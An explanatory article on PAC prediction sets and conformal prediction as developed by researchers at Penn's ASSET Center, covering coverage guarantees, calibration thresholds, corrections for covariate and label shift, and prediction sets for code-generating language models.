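# Prediction sets and uncertainty quantification at Penn's ASSET Center

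## What a prediction set guarantees, and how the Penn group builds one

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a machine-learning model outputs in place of a single answer. For example, an ordinary classifier names one disease for a patient, while a set predictor may name two and leave the doctor to tell them apart. A set is correct if it contains the true answer, and the predictor's coverage is the share of cases in which its sets are correct. A predictor can reach full coverage by listing every possible answer, so the difficulty is keeping the sets small while proving that they omit the true answer no more often than the user tolerates.

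At the University of Pennsylvania, the computer scientists Osbert Bastani and Insup Lee, the statistician Edgar Dobriban and their collaborators have built such sets for neural networks and, later, for language models. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its basic form, and calls prediction sets "confidence sets". Sangdon Park's doctoral thesis at Penn, *Uncertainty Estimation Toward Safe AI* (2021), presents the work as a contribution to safety, arguing that learned predictors will sometimes be wrong, so a system that acts on them needs a trustworthy measure of its uncertainty.

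### The center and its people

Much of this research is now part of the ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness). Penn's engineering school opened the center in the summer of 2022 with the computer scientist Rajeev Alur as director. In *About ASSET*, Alur described its aim as developing science and tools that let designers guarantee reliable operation. The center chose medicine as its first field of application. About a year later, it had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students. By then, Bastani was describing a chatbot add-on that would attach a probability to each answer and list the other plausible answers.

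Amazon Web Services pays for part of the doctoral research. It supported 10 students in the first two years. According to the ASSET Center, it then gave $840,000 for 12 students in 2025 and the same in 2026. Several of the 2026 fellows work on prediction sets or related measures of uncertainty. One is Ramya Ramalingam, whom Bastani and Aaron Roth advise.

The ASSET label fits the earlier papers only loosely, because Park and colleagues published them before the center existed. The 2021 conference slides for *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifier*, by Park, Li and colleagues, list the older PRECISE Center as their affiliation. According to Lee's *Welcome to PRECISE!*, that center dates from September 2008 and studies cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machinery such as vehicles and medical devices. Bastani belongs to both centers. *PAC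 Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, lists Dobriban under the statistics department of the Wharton School, Penn's business school.

### Three guarantees, one diagnosis

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses a medical example that helps distinguish the possible guarantees. A patient has one of four diseases: A, B, C or D. A basic classifier outputs B, a probabilistic model outputs B with 75% probability, and a set predictor outputs {B, D} at a 95% confidence level.

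The 75% helps the doctor only if it is calibrated, meaning that when the model gives a disease a probability of 75%, the patient has it about 75% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Park and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and so puts too much probability on its top answer. Even with calibrated probabilities, the doctor still has to decide which diseases to keep on the list.

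Marginal coverage is a guarantee about the list itself. Write ε for the miss rate that the user tolerates, here 5%. The requirement is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − ε.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, achieves this without assuming any form for the distribution of the data. In the common "split" version, the user holds back n labelled examples from training as a calibration set. A score function, often the model's own probability, measures how well an answer fits an input. The user ranks the scores of the true answers in the calibration set and picks a threshold from the ranking. The prediction set for a new patient contains every disease that scores at or above the threshold. The method assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new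 case is equally likely.

Marginal coverage is an average over both patients and the calibration sets that the hospital might draw. Coverage may be higher for some kinds of patient and lower for others, so the theorem doesn't justify Bellotti and Zhao's reading of {B, D} as meaning that this patient has B or D with 95% probability. In practice, the hospital also draws only one calibration set, and if it is an unlucky one, the prediction sets will miss the true diagnosis too often for as long as the system runs.

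A PAC guarantee deals with the unlucky draw. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Besides ε, the user picks δ, the tolerated chance that the calibration set breaks the guarantee:

P over calibration sets [ P over patients (the set misses the true answer) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated their own copy of a model with ε = δ = 0.05, we would expect at least 950 of them to get a system that misses at most 5% of diagnoses. That 5% is still an average over patients, and there is no simple way to guarantee it for each patient. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that when inputs practically never repeat, a method that guarantees coverage for every single input, under every possible distribution, would have to list on average at least a fraction 1 − ε of all possible answers.

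### From a trained network to a threshold

The algorithm of Park and colleagues needs three separate batches of labelled data. On the largest, the user trains the network in the ordinary way, so that it outputs a probability f(y | x) for every answer y to an input x. A smaller batch serves to correct the network's overconfidence by temperature scaling. The user raises every probability to a power τ, rescales the results so that they sum to one,

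f_τ(y | x) ∝ f(y | x)^τ,

and picks the τ that makes the true answers in this batch most probable. A τ below 1 flattens the probabilities and a τ above 1 sharpens them. Since τ is a single number, a small batch suffices and there is little room to overfit.

What remains is the calibration set. For each of its n examples the user computes the rescaled probability of the true answer, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. Any threshold along this ranking misses exactly the examples below it. A higher threshold means smaller sets and more misses, so the user looks for the largest number of misses k that is still safe. It is the largest k for which

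Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The threshold is then the (k + 1)th lowest score, and the prediction set for a new input holds every answer whose rescaled probability reaches it.

The sum is the lower tail of the binomial distribution, which is the chance of at most k events in n independent trials when each has probability ε. It applies here because each calibration example has probability ε of scoring below t*, the threshold at which the true miss rate would be exactly ε, so the number of examples that do so is binomial. The chosen threshold is too high only if it lies above t*, which can happen only if at most k of the calibration scores fell below t*. The choice of k keeps the probability of that under δ.

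This argument assumes almost nothing about the network. Any score function works if the user fixes it before calibration, and a poor one makes the sets larger without reducing coverage. The argument does require calibration examples and new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it no longer holds if the distribution changes. It also makes the technical assumption that no two scores are equal.

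It may seem odd that temperature scaling should affect the sets at all, since it never reorders the answers to a single input. It does change how the answers to one input compare with the answers to another, and one threshold has to serve every input. Park and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. For an input x the network outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and for an input x′ it outputs (3/4, 1/4, 0). Suppose that the user wants both live answers to x′ in its set. Without rescaling, the threshold must come down to 1/4, and then all three answers to x get in as well, which makes five answers in total. A τ close to zero leaves x as it was and turns x′ into roughly (1/2, 1/2, 0). A threshold of 2/5 now admits both answers to x′ and none to x. That makes two answers in total, at the price of a certain miss on x, which has to fit within the k allowed. (The paper's appendix ascribes the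 flattening to a very large τ, but with τ as an exponent it is a small τ that flattens.)

Rescaling tends to make the sets smaller, but no theorem guarantees this. It shrank the sets for one older image classifier, AlexNet, but enlarged them for another, GoogLeNet, so Park and colleagues suggest that users may need to consider the sets both with and without rescaling.

### A hundred patients

With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial tail is 2.4% at k = 4 and 5.8% at k = 5. The PAC rule therefore allows 4 misses, and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Ordinary split conformal prediction, which is designed only for 90% marginal coverage, allows 9 misses, which is ε(n + 1) − 1 rounded down.

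| Misses allowed among 100 | Chance that true coverage is below 90% | Coverage averaged over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (PAC rule) | 2.4% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.1% |
| 9 (split conformal) | 45.1% | 90.1% |

Both rules keep their guarantee. With 9 misses, coverage averages just above 90%, but a hospital that calibrates once has a 45% chance of coverage below 90% and roughly a one in twenty chance of coverage below 85%. The PAC rule protects against this by using larger sets, so coverage averages 95% although the user asked for only 90%. The surplus shrinks as n grows.

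Stricter settings need more data. For most of their experiments Park and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The smallest usable calibration set is then one with which even zero misses would be convincing, that is, (1 − ε)ⁿ < δ, and this takes 1,146 examples. A standard tool from learning theory, the VC bound (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), limits the gap between observed and true error for all thresholds at once. It allows an observed miss rate of

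ε − √[(ln 2n + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n],

which stays negative until n reaches about 271,000. A simplified bound in Vovk's paper needs about 57,600. The two general bounds require data roughly in proportion to 1/ε², whereas the direct count, when it allows no misses, requires data in proportion to 1/ε. At a tolerance of 1% that difference decides whether a project can afford the guarantee.

### The experiments

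Park and colleagues first tried the algorithm on ResNet, an image classifier, with 20,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the strict settings above, the binomial rule allows roughly 140 misses, or 0.7%. The VC correction is about 0.035, more than three times the tolerance, so the version using it could not produce valid sets. Rescaling made the largest sets noticeably smaller. The sets were much larger for images that ResNet misclassified than for those it got right, so a large set can serve as a warning of a possible error. Tightening ε enlarged the sets far more than tightening δ did.

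They also compared their sets with a shortcut many users would try, which is to add up the network's probabilities, starting with the highest, until they reach 99%. The shortcut did not reliably keep the miss rate under 1%. With rescaled probabilities on ImageNet it came close, but its sets were much larger than the algorithm's.

In the object-tracking experiment, the answer is continuous. A network takes two adjacent video frames and the object's bounding box in the earlier one, and predicts a mean and a variance for each of the box's four coordinates in the later frame. The prediction set is an ellipsoid around the mean. Park and colleagues split 99 videos at random into parts for training, calibration and testing. The number of frame pairs used for calibration is 22,761 in their text but 5,000 in the caption to the results. The trends resembled those on ImageNet. The theory fits this case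 less well because the thousands of calibration pairs come from a few dozen videos, and pairs from the same video resemble each other. The pairs are therefore not independent draws, and the binomial argument does not strictly cover them.

The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot, a common benchmark for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). A network predicts the robot's next 20 states from its starting state, and the prediction set has to contain the whole trajectory. Each step begins from an uncertain state, so Park and colleagues add up the predicted variances from step to step, and they fit a separate τ for each of the 20 steps. With 5,000 simulated runs for calibration, rescaling made the sets much smaller, mostly by shrinking the largest ones, and adding up the variances had a smaller effect. Separate runs are much closer to independent draws than video frames are,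 but the robot's control policy has to stay fixed, because a robot that keeps learning will visit different states.

A test in the appendix, closer to practice, uses low-blood-oxygen alarms from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The patients were around one year old, and each alarm was labeled true or false. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, the system silenced an alarm only when its prediction set contained only "false alarm". It silenced 176 of 630 false alarms (28%) and 13 of 187 true ones (7%). Those 13 misses are 1.6% of all 817 alarms, which is within the 2% tolerance. Park and colleagues interpret the guarantee to mean that a silenced alarm is false with probability at least 98%, but 13 of the 189 silenced alarms, nearly 7%, were real. The guarantee averages over all alarms, not just the silenced ones, and here every miss was a true alarm.

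Park and colleagues tested prediction sets on two small regression datasets, with calibration sets of 70 and 100 examples. On one dataset, the prediction sets missed the true value in 12.5% of test cases, above the 10% tolerance. They attribute this to δ = 0.05, which allows up to a 5% chance that an unrepresentative calibration set will produce prediction sets that exceed the tolerance.

### How much of this was new

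The guarantee itself was already known. Park and colleagues acknowledge that, with some work, one can show their theorem is equivalent to a result in the 2013 journal version of Vovk's paper. Vovk explains how to derive that result from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which statisticians began to develop in the 1940s.

For the same hundred patients, ordinary split conformal prediction with a nominal miss rate of 5%, instead of the PAC rule's 10%, allows 4 misses (0.05 × 101 − 1, rounded down). This gives the same threshold as the PAC rule, and so the same prediction sets. A PAC prediction set is an ordinary conformal set at a stricter nominal level, together with a theorem for calculating how much stricter that level must be.

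Park and colleagues claim four contributions of their own: they use temperature scaling to get scores that suit deep networks, connect the method to generalization bounds from learning theory, give an explicit and efficient algorithm, and extend the method to models for reinforcement learning. These mostly make the method easier to use. The ImageNet results suggest that they mattered, because with the same guarantee, the VC bound would have given that network no sets at all, and raw probabilities would have given it larger ones.

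### Sets that a user can act on

Coverage leaves open what the sets look like, and more recent work at Penn has turned to that. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, start from the needs of the person who receives the set. A set with one answer allows a decision at once, while a set with two or more may call for a human check. Most earlier methods keep the average size down. Wang and colleagues look for sets that minimize

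P(the set has more than one answer) + λ × (average size)

subject to marginal coverage, where λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 the method becomes all-or-nothing and outputs either the top answer alone or every possible answer. As λ grows without limit, it turns into a plain threshold on the probability, the same form of set that Park and colleagues use.

Suppose that a set gains η for each unit of probability it contains, loses λ for each answer, and loses another 1 if it has more than one answer. As η rises from zero, the best set grows from empty to full, and an answer's new score is the η at which it enters. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the top answer enters at η = 0.17. The other two enter together at 3.0, because the penalty of 1 applies only once and adding the third answer loses only another 0.1. A low score now means a good fit, so the threshold becomes an upper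 limit. Calibration otherwise proceeds as before.

Wang and colleagues tested the method at ε = 0.05 on ImageNet, on microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes, and on the language model Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Data | Plain threshold: average size | Plain threshold: more than one answer | Singleton-optimized: average size | Singleton-optimized: more than one answer |
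|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet152) | 2.27 | 46.6% | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| Kidney cells | 2.65 | 78.8% | 2.85 | 63.8% |
| MMLU | 2.43 | 67.5% | 2.48 | 58.7% |

The gain is real and the method increases average set size only a little, though on ImageNet it also produced slightly more very large sets. On the kidney cells and the exam questions, most sets still hold several answers, because no choice of score can make up for what the model has not learned. The guarantee here is only marginal, but Vovk's theorem holds for any score function, so a user who wants PAC protection could keep the new score and allow fewer misses in calibration. If two employees can each check one answer, the same derivation gives a score that penalizes only sets of three or more.

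Two of the 2026 fellows listed by the ASSET Center, Shayan Kiyani and Ryan Chan, work on related problems. In 2024, Kiyani and colleagues proposed replacing the split conformal step with a training procedure that directly optimizes for short sets. Chan has used conformal methods to measure the uncertainty of language models in reasoning tasks.

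## Keeping the guarantee when the data change

A PAC guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose an image classifier's prediction sets miss the true label for 2% of photographs and 30% of sketches. If the calibration set has nine photographs for every sketch, the overall miss rate is 4.8%, just within a tolerance of 5%. If users then send in photographs and sketches in equal numbers, the miss rate rises to 16%, even though the classifier and threshold haven't changed. A larger calibration set with the same mix wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate for that mix.

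Users can restore the guarantee by labelling some new examples and calibrating again, but labels can be slow or expensive to get. The Penn group therefore studies the case where users have labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled inputs from the new one. These data contain no direct evidence of how the new inputs relate to their labels, so every method has to assume that something about the old distribution still holds in the new one.

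### Two assumptions about what stays the same

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network learns from day and night images but operates only at night. Adversarial images are a harder case. An attacker might alter the pixels in a photo of a sea turtle so slightly that a person still recognizes the turtle but the classifier does not. The correct label hasn't changed, so this too counts as covariate shift. However, the old data contain practically no such images, and reweighting old examples cannot supply them.

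Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Suppose 80% of people with the disease have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. When 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with a fever has a 7% chance of having it. When 10% have it, the chance is 47%. A method designed for covariate shift would still use 7%, because it assumes that the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. The user has to know enough about the application to choose between the two assumptions.

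### Making a new calibration set out of the old one

Park and colleagues call their algorithm for covariate shift PS-W. It relies on the importance weight of each input,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p and q are the probability densities of inputs in the old and the new data. An input that is three times as common in the new data has a weight of 3. Let b be an upper limit on the weights. For every calibration example, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the example if the number is at most w(x)/b. An example with weight b always survives, and one with weight b/10 survives one time in ten. This is rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann published in 1951. The survivors have the same mix of inputs as the new data, and under covariate shift their labels are right for the new data as well. The basic PAC algorithm can then set its threshold from them.

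This method discards data. The weights average 1 over the old distribution, so about n/b of the n examples remain, where b is the maximum weight. With 50,000 examples and a maximum weight of 10, about 5,000 remain. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the binomial rule allows a miss rate of about 9.4% among 50,000 calibration examples and about 8.2% among 5,000, so the prediction sets become somewhat larger. With a maximum weight of 100, only about 500 examples remain and the allowed rate drops below 5%.

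In practice nobody knows the weights, so PS-W estimates them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If this classifier assigns probability g to an input being old, then 1/g − 1 is a rough estimate of that input's weight. The algorithm sorts the inputs into ten bins by this estimate and calculates what share of the old inputs and what share of the new inputs fall into each bin. Exact binomial confidence intervals around the two shares then give an interval for the weight. For example, if a bin holds between 9.5% and 10.5% of the old inputs and between 29% and 31% of the new ones, the weight lies between 29/10.5 and 31/9.5, or roughly 2.8 and 3.3. PS-W then widens the interval by a smoothness parameter E to allow for variation within the bin.

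The threshold has to be safe for every combination of weights inside these intervals, so it is enough to check the worst one. Keeping a missed example raises the estimated miss rate, and keeping a covered example lowers it. PS-W therefore gives each missed example its highest possible weight and each covered example its lowest. This is more pessimistic than necessary, since the true weights must average 1 and those in the worst combination usually don't. Park and colleagues considered adding that constraint but found the resulting problem hard to solve exactly. Half of the user's δ allows for failure of the weight intervals, and the other half for failure in the choice of threshold.

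### Tests on drawings, infographics and damaged photographs

DomainNet contains images in 345 classes and six styles. Park and colleagues calibrated on 50,000 images of all styles and then tested on one style at a time. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they calibrated on 20,000 ordinary photographs and tested on two altered versions, one with 13 kinds of synthetic corruption and the other with an adversarial attack. All the methods used the same kind of network, which had also seen unlabelled images from the new distribution during training. The tolerance was ε = 0.1, with δ = 0.00001, and the figures are averages over 100 random trials.

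| New data | Uncorrected PAC sets: misses (average size) | Weighted conformal: misses (average size) | PS-W: misses (average size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 9.4% (10.5) | 9.9% (9.5) | 7.0% (17.0) |
| Sketches | 14.2% (13.1) | 11.6% (18.6) | 7.8% (40.3) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15.4) | 11.3% (30.0) | 7.6% (52.8) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (5.9) | 9.7% (3.8) | 6.7% (6.1) |
| Photographs | 7.9% (8.7) | 8.7% (7.2) | 6.8% (11.8) |
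| Clip art | 10.5% (10.2) | 10.1% (10.9) | 6.0% (25.7) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36.4) | 11.4% (165.1) | 7.8% (216.4) |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 12.7% (9.3) | 11.1% (67.0) | 6.1% (35.8) |
| Adversarial ImageNet | 9.0% (5.5) | 9.6% (4.7) | 4.9% (13.9) |

The uncorrected sets exceeded the tolerance on five of the nine tests, while PS-W stayed within it on all nine. On infographics, where the network's top answer was wrong 71% of the time, PS-W met the guarantee only with sets that averaged 216 of the 345 classes, which would be of little use. PS-W also gave larger sets when the data had not changed. With all styles present in both samples, its sets averaged 17 classes, compared with 10.5 for the uncorrected method.

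Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps all the calibration examples and gives each a weight in the ranking. It aims only for marginal coverage, a weaker guarantee, but it failed to achieve even that on sketches, where its error rate averaged 11.6% over the trials, above the 10% limit. This is probably because the method assumes exact weights and Park and colleagues could supply only estimates. A variant of PS-W that used a single estimated weight per bin instead of an interval also had error rates above 10% on sketches, paintings and infographics, which is good evidence that the intervals are needed.

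The adversarial test shows less than it seems to, because most of the protection came from retraining. The attack made an ordinary ResNet101 wrong on 99.97% of the images. After training with unlabelled attacked images, the error fell to 28%, and the uncorrected prediction sets were already within the tolerance. The attack also targeted a different network from the one that produced the prediction sets, and an attacker who adapts to the retrained network could change the distribution again.

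### When the answers change in frequency

For label shift each class has one weight, its new frequency divided by its old one. The new frequencies are unknown because the new data have no labels. However, the user can count how often the classifier predicts each class on the new data, and can measure on the old data how often it confuses one class with another. Write C for the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of old examples that belong to class j and that the classifier labels i. Write q for the list of predicted shares in the new data. If the inputs typical of each class have not changed, then

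C w = q,

and solving these equations gives the weights w.

In an example with two classes that are equally common in the old data, a classifier is right on 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. The rows of C are then (0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.40). On the new data, the classifier predicts class 1 for 34% of inputs and class 2 for 66%. Gaussian elimination subtracts one ninth of the first row from the second, which leaves 0.389 w₂ = 0.622, so w₂ = 1.6. The first row then gives w₁ = 0.4, which means class 1 has fallen from 50% of cases to 20%.

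All six numbers in this calculation are estimates from samples. Si and colleagues put an exact binomial interval around each and carry the intervals through every step of the elimination, always combining the endpoints that give the lowest and highest results. If each number in the example is uncertain by 0.01 either way, w₂ lies between 1.50 and 1.71 and w₁ between 0.31 and 0.49, an uncertainty of more than 20% in w₁. The resulting intervals then go into the same worst-case rejection sampling as in PS-W. With K classes, K² + K input intervals must all hold at once (182 for 13 classes), so each gets only a small share of δ.

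Si and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, each with 100 repetitions. The table gives the largest shift for each dataset and the class that grew the most.

| Dataset | Task | Old share of that class | New share | Largest true weight | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart | Heart attack risk, 2 classes | 6% | 36.4% | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 0.1 |
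| AG News | News topics, 4 classes | 7.7% | 62.5% | 8.1 | 0.05 |
| Entity-13 | Images, 13 classes | 7.7% | 43.7% | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| ChestX-ray | Lung findings, 6 classes | 4.5% | 44.5% | 9.9 | 0.3 |

The method satisfied the PAC guarantee in every experiment. Neither the uncorrected sets nor a version that ignored the uncertainty in the weights did so consistently. The only other method that always met the guarantee was a cruder one, which keeps all the old examples but divides the tolerance ε by the largest possible weight. Its sets were larger, except when the shift was small and data were limited, where the sizes were similar. On the chest X-rays the tolerance was 30%, so the sets could omit the true finding in almost a third of cases and still meet the guarantee.

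### Premises that the data cannot confirm

Si and colleagues created their shifts by resampling the same datasets, so the inputs typical of each class stayed the same. In a hospital, a surge in one disease may coincide with new scanners or with patients who arrive at an earlier stage, and then the equations for w no longer hold. The method also needs a reasonably accurate classifier. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, the confusion matrix has no inverse. If the intervals are too wide, the elimination may have to divide by a range that includes zero, in which case the algorithm stops without an answer.

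PS-W needs a stricter form of the covariate shift assumption because it estimates its weights from the 2,048 features that the network computes for an image, not from the image itself. The relation between these features and the label has to stay the same when the data change. Park and colleagues handle corrupted and adversarial images, which the old data lack, with training that encourages the network to give old and new images similar features. But if the network gives corrupted wolves the features of clean dogs, the two samples will look alike even though their labels differ. Only labels from the new data would reveal the error.

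The weights also need a finite upper limit. An input that can occur in the new data but never in the old has no finite weight, and neither does a disease missing from the old records. PS-W takes its limit b from the bin with the highest upper bound. A rare kind of input with a very large weight can therefore go unnoticed in a bin whose average weight is moderate.

The smoothness parameter E is supposed to rule this out. It limits how much the densities p and q may vary within a bin, and the theorem holds if the user's value of E is large enough. Guaranteeing a small E in general requires the number of bins to grow exponentially with the number of features. Park and colleagues used ten bins, set E to 0.001 by hand, and acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose it. In their experiments even E = 0 kept the miss rate within the tolerance, which suggests that the estimated weights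 were good on those images. They could check this because they had labels for the test images, but a user without new labels has to trust that another application will behave the same way.

### What is impossible without such assumptions

It would be better to have a method that needs no hand-set parameter. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that no useful one exists if the guarantee must hold at a finite sample size for every possible covariate shift. Suppose that inputs and answers are continuous, and that a method gives a PAC guarantee in the new data whatever the shift. Then for practically every possible answer y, under any distribution,

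P(the set omits y) ≤ ε + δ.

The bound applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. With ε = δ = 0.05, a method that predicts blood pressure would have to include almost any given value, however absurd, in at least 90% of its sets. The slides *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, by Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, describe a method that satisfies the guarantee but is completely uninformative. It outputs all real numbers with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise.

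The proof uses a theorem by Shah and Peters on the difficulty of testing conditional independence. Roughly, a finite sample of continuous inputs is not enough to distinguish a smooth shift from one that varies wildly between the sampled points, so a method whose guarantee must hold under both can never return a small set.

This does not contradict PS-W, because PS-W's theorem covers only shifts whose true weights lie inside the estimated intervals, which the parameter E makes plausible. The impossibility result of Qiu and colleagues also places no limit on the size of the weights. If the weights are known to be at most b, a miss can become at most b times as frequent in the new data, so a user can calibrate on the old data with tolerance ε/b and get a valid finite-sample guarantee. But the limit has to come from outside knowledge, and the resulting sets can be very large. When Park and colleagues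 tried this approach with estimated limits, it returned all 345 classes for infographics and all 1,000 for both versions of ImageNet.

Qiu and colleagues chose to relax the guarantee. Their method, PredSet-1Step, promises that

P(miss rate in the new data ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ − (an error that tends to zero as the sample grows).

For each candidate threshold, the method learns one function to predict the chance of a miss for a given input and another to predict the chance that the input comes from the old data, which gives the weight. It first estimates the new miss rate by averaging the predicted chance of a miss over the new inputs. It then corrects this estimate by adding the weighted average of actual minus predicted misses on the labelled old examples. It computes an upper confidence limit for the corrected miss rate and chooses the highest threshold for which this limit, and the limit for every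 lower candidate, is below ε.

The correction allows accuracy in one function to compensate for errors in the other. The bound on the error in the guarantee is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors, where n is the total number of examples. This bound can shrink very slowly. If both estimation errors fall like n^(−1/3), it falls like n^(−1/12), and halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues think that the bound can probably be improved, but at any given sample size a user doesn't know how far the real confidence is from 1 − δ. The method still assumes that the relation between input and answer doesn't change and that the weights have a finite limit, although the user need not know that limit.

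The researchers applied PredSet-1Step to predicting HIV infection in a South African cohort, with urban and rural communities as the old data and communities on the edges of cities as the new. The target coverage was 95%. PredSet-1Step's coverage was 95.98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.83% to 96.89%, while the uncorrected method's was 91.89%. The result is useful evidence because the shift occurred naturally and was not created by resampling, but it comes from a single dataset.

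Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, developed a related method at the same time. Under their guarantee, the confidence stays at 1 − δ, but the miss rate can exceed ε by an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The sets are generally smaller, but the miss rate may often be slightly above ε. Qiu and colleagues argue that their version suits safety applications better because it is usually a little too cautious.

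### Images and other inputs with many dimensions

All these corrections depend on a good estimate of the weights, which is hard to get for images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the weight function altogether. They replace the single threshold with a function h(x), so that each input has its own. A low score means a good fit here, so h(x) is an upper limit. They choose h, together with a scaling number β, to minimize

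E_old[pinball loss of h] + λ (E_old[β²h²] − 2 E_new[βh]),

where E_old and E_new are averages over the old and the new data, and λ sets the strength of the second part.

The pinball loss is a standard tool for fitting quantiles. With ε = 0.1, it penalises each unit by which the threshold is too low nine times as heavily as each unit by which it is too high. The part in brackets pulls βh towards the weight function w. This requires no estimate of w, because the average of w(x)h(x) over the old data equals the average of h(x) over the new data. The squared distance E_old[(βh − w)²] therefore reduces to the two averages in brackets plus a constant that h does not affect, and the user can compute both averages from unlabelled inputs.

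At the minimum of the pinball loss, no small change to h reduces the loss any further. For a change in the direction of w, this condition is the same as coverage of 1 − ε in the new data, which is why the pull towards w matters. Joshi and colleagues prove that the full method covers at least 1 − ε with unlimited data and a class of candidate functions that includes w. With finite data, coverage may fall short by two amounts. One vanishes as the samples grow. The other depends on how far w lies from the nearest candidate function, and more data does not remove it.

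Their main test used microscope images of cells under 1,339 genetic treatments, from 51 laboratory experiments that differed in lighting and other conditions. They trained a network on 37 of the experiments to identify the treatment in each image, then tested it on each of the other 14, using the remaining 13 as calibration data. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points |
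|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 1.56 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2.62 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 |
| Protection against all shifts of a limited size | 5.25 |
| Split conformal prediction, uncorrected | 5.36 |

The sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so the improvement did not come from adding more answers. On a second dataset, used to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 127 variables, the method was again closer to the target than the other methods. The comparison did not include PS-W, and coverage of 88% and 92% score equally well on the measure used. A user who needs the miss rate to stay below a fixed limit would have to set a stricter ε, but the theorem gives no practical way to calculate how much stricter, because part of the possible shortfall depends on the unknown weights.

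## What counts as a correct answer from a language model

The methods described so far need a fixed list of answers or a range of numbers, and a clear test of whether the set contains the true answer. Free text has neither. A language model can answer a question in endlessly many ways, so nobody can list all the texts that score above a threshold. The calibration data usually record one wording of the right answer, such as "James Mason", while the model may write "It was the actor James Mason". If only an exact match counted, a set containing just the second wording would be marked wrong even though the answer is correct.

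Researchers therefore have to decide what a set of texts looks like and which texts count as true. Each calibration example is then either a hit or a miss, and they can choose the threshold much as before. The theorems hold whether the definition of correctness is lax or strict, so the value of the guarantee depends on the definition.

### Programs with holes

Computer code has a structure that makes large sets of programs easy to write down. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) uses partial programs, in which holes replace some of the code. A partial program stands for every program that filling the holes could produce. In one example, a language model had to write a database query that counts car models from the United States. It joined the table of countries to the table of car makers but left out the table of car models. The algorithm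 replaced the details of the join with holes, so the prediction set contained the correct query even though the language model's own query was wrong.

Each hole must replace a whole branch of the program's syntax tree, which shows how the units of code nest. The algorithm may turn `print([1,2,3])` into `print([??])`, but not into `print([??)`, which would leave a bracket unmatched.

To decide what to delete, the algorithm uses the probability p(v) that the model gave to each smallest unit v of the tree. For a threshold τ, it deletes as few units as possible while ensuring that

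Σ −log p(v) ≤ τ, summed over the units it keeps.

The product of the kept units' probabilities must therefore be at least e^(−τ). Suppose a line of code has three units with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If the minimum is 0.7, deleting the 0.5 unit is enough, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the minimum is 0.85, the 0.8 unit must be deleted too. The user also limits the number of holes.

An integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization over whole-number choices, finds the deletions for a series of thresholds at once. It must keep the sets nested, so that any code it deletes at one threshold stays deleted at every stricter one. A calibration example is a hit if all the code that the algorithm keeps also occurs in the recorded program. Stricter thresholds can therefore only turn misses into hits, so the binomial rule of Park and colleagues can be used to pick the threshold.

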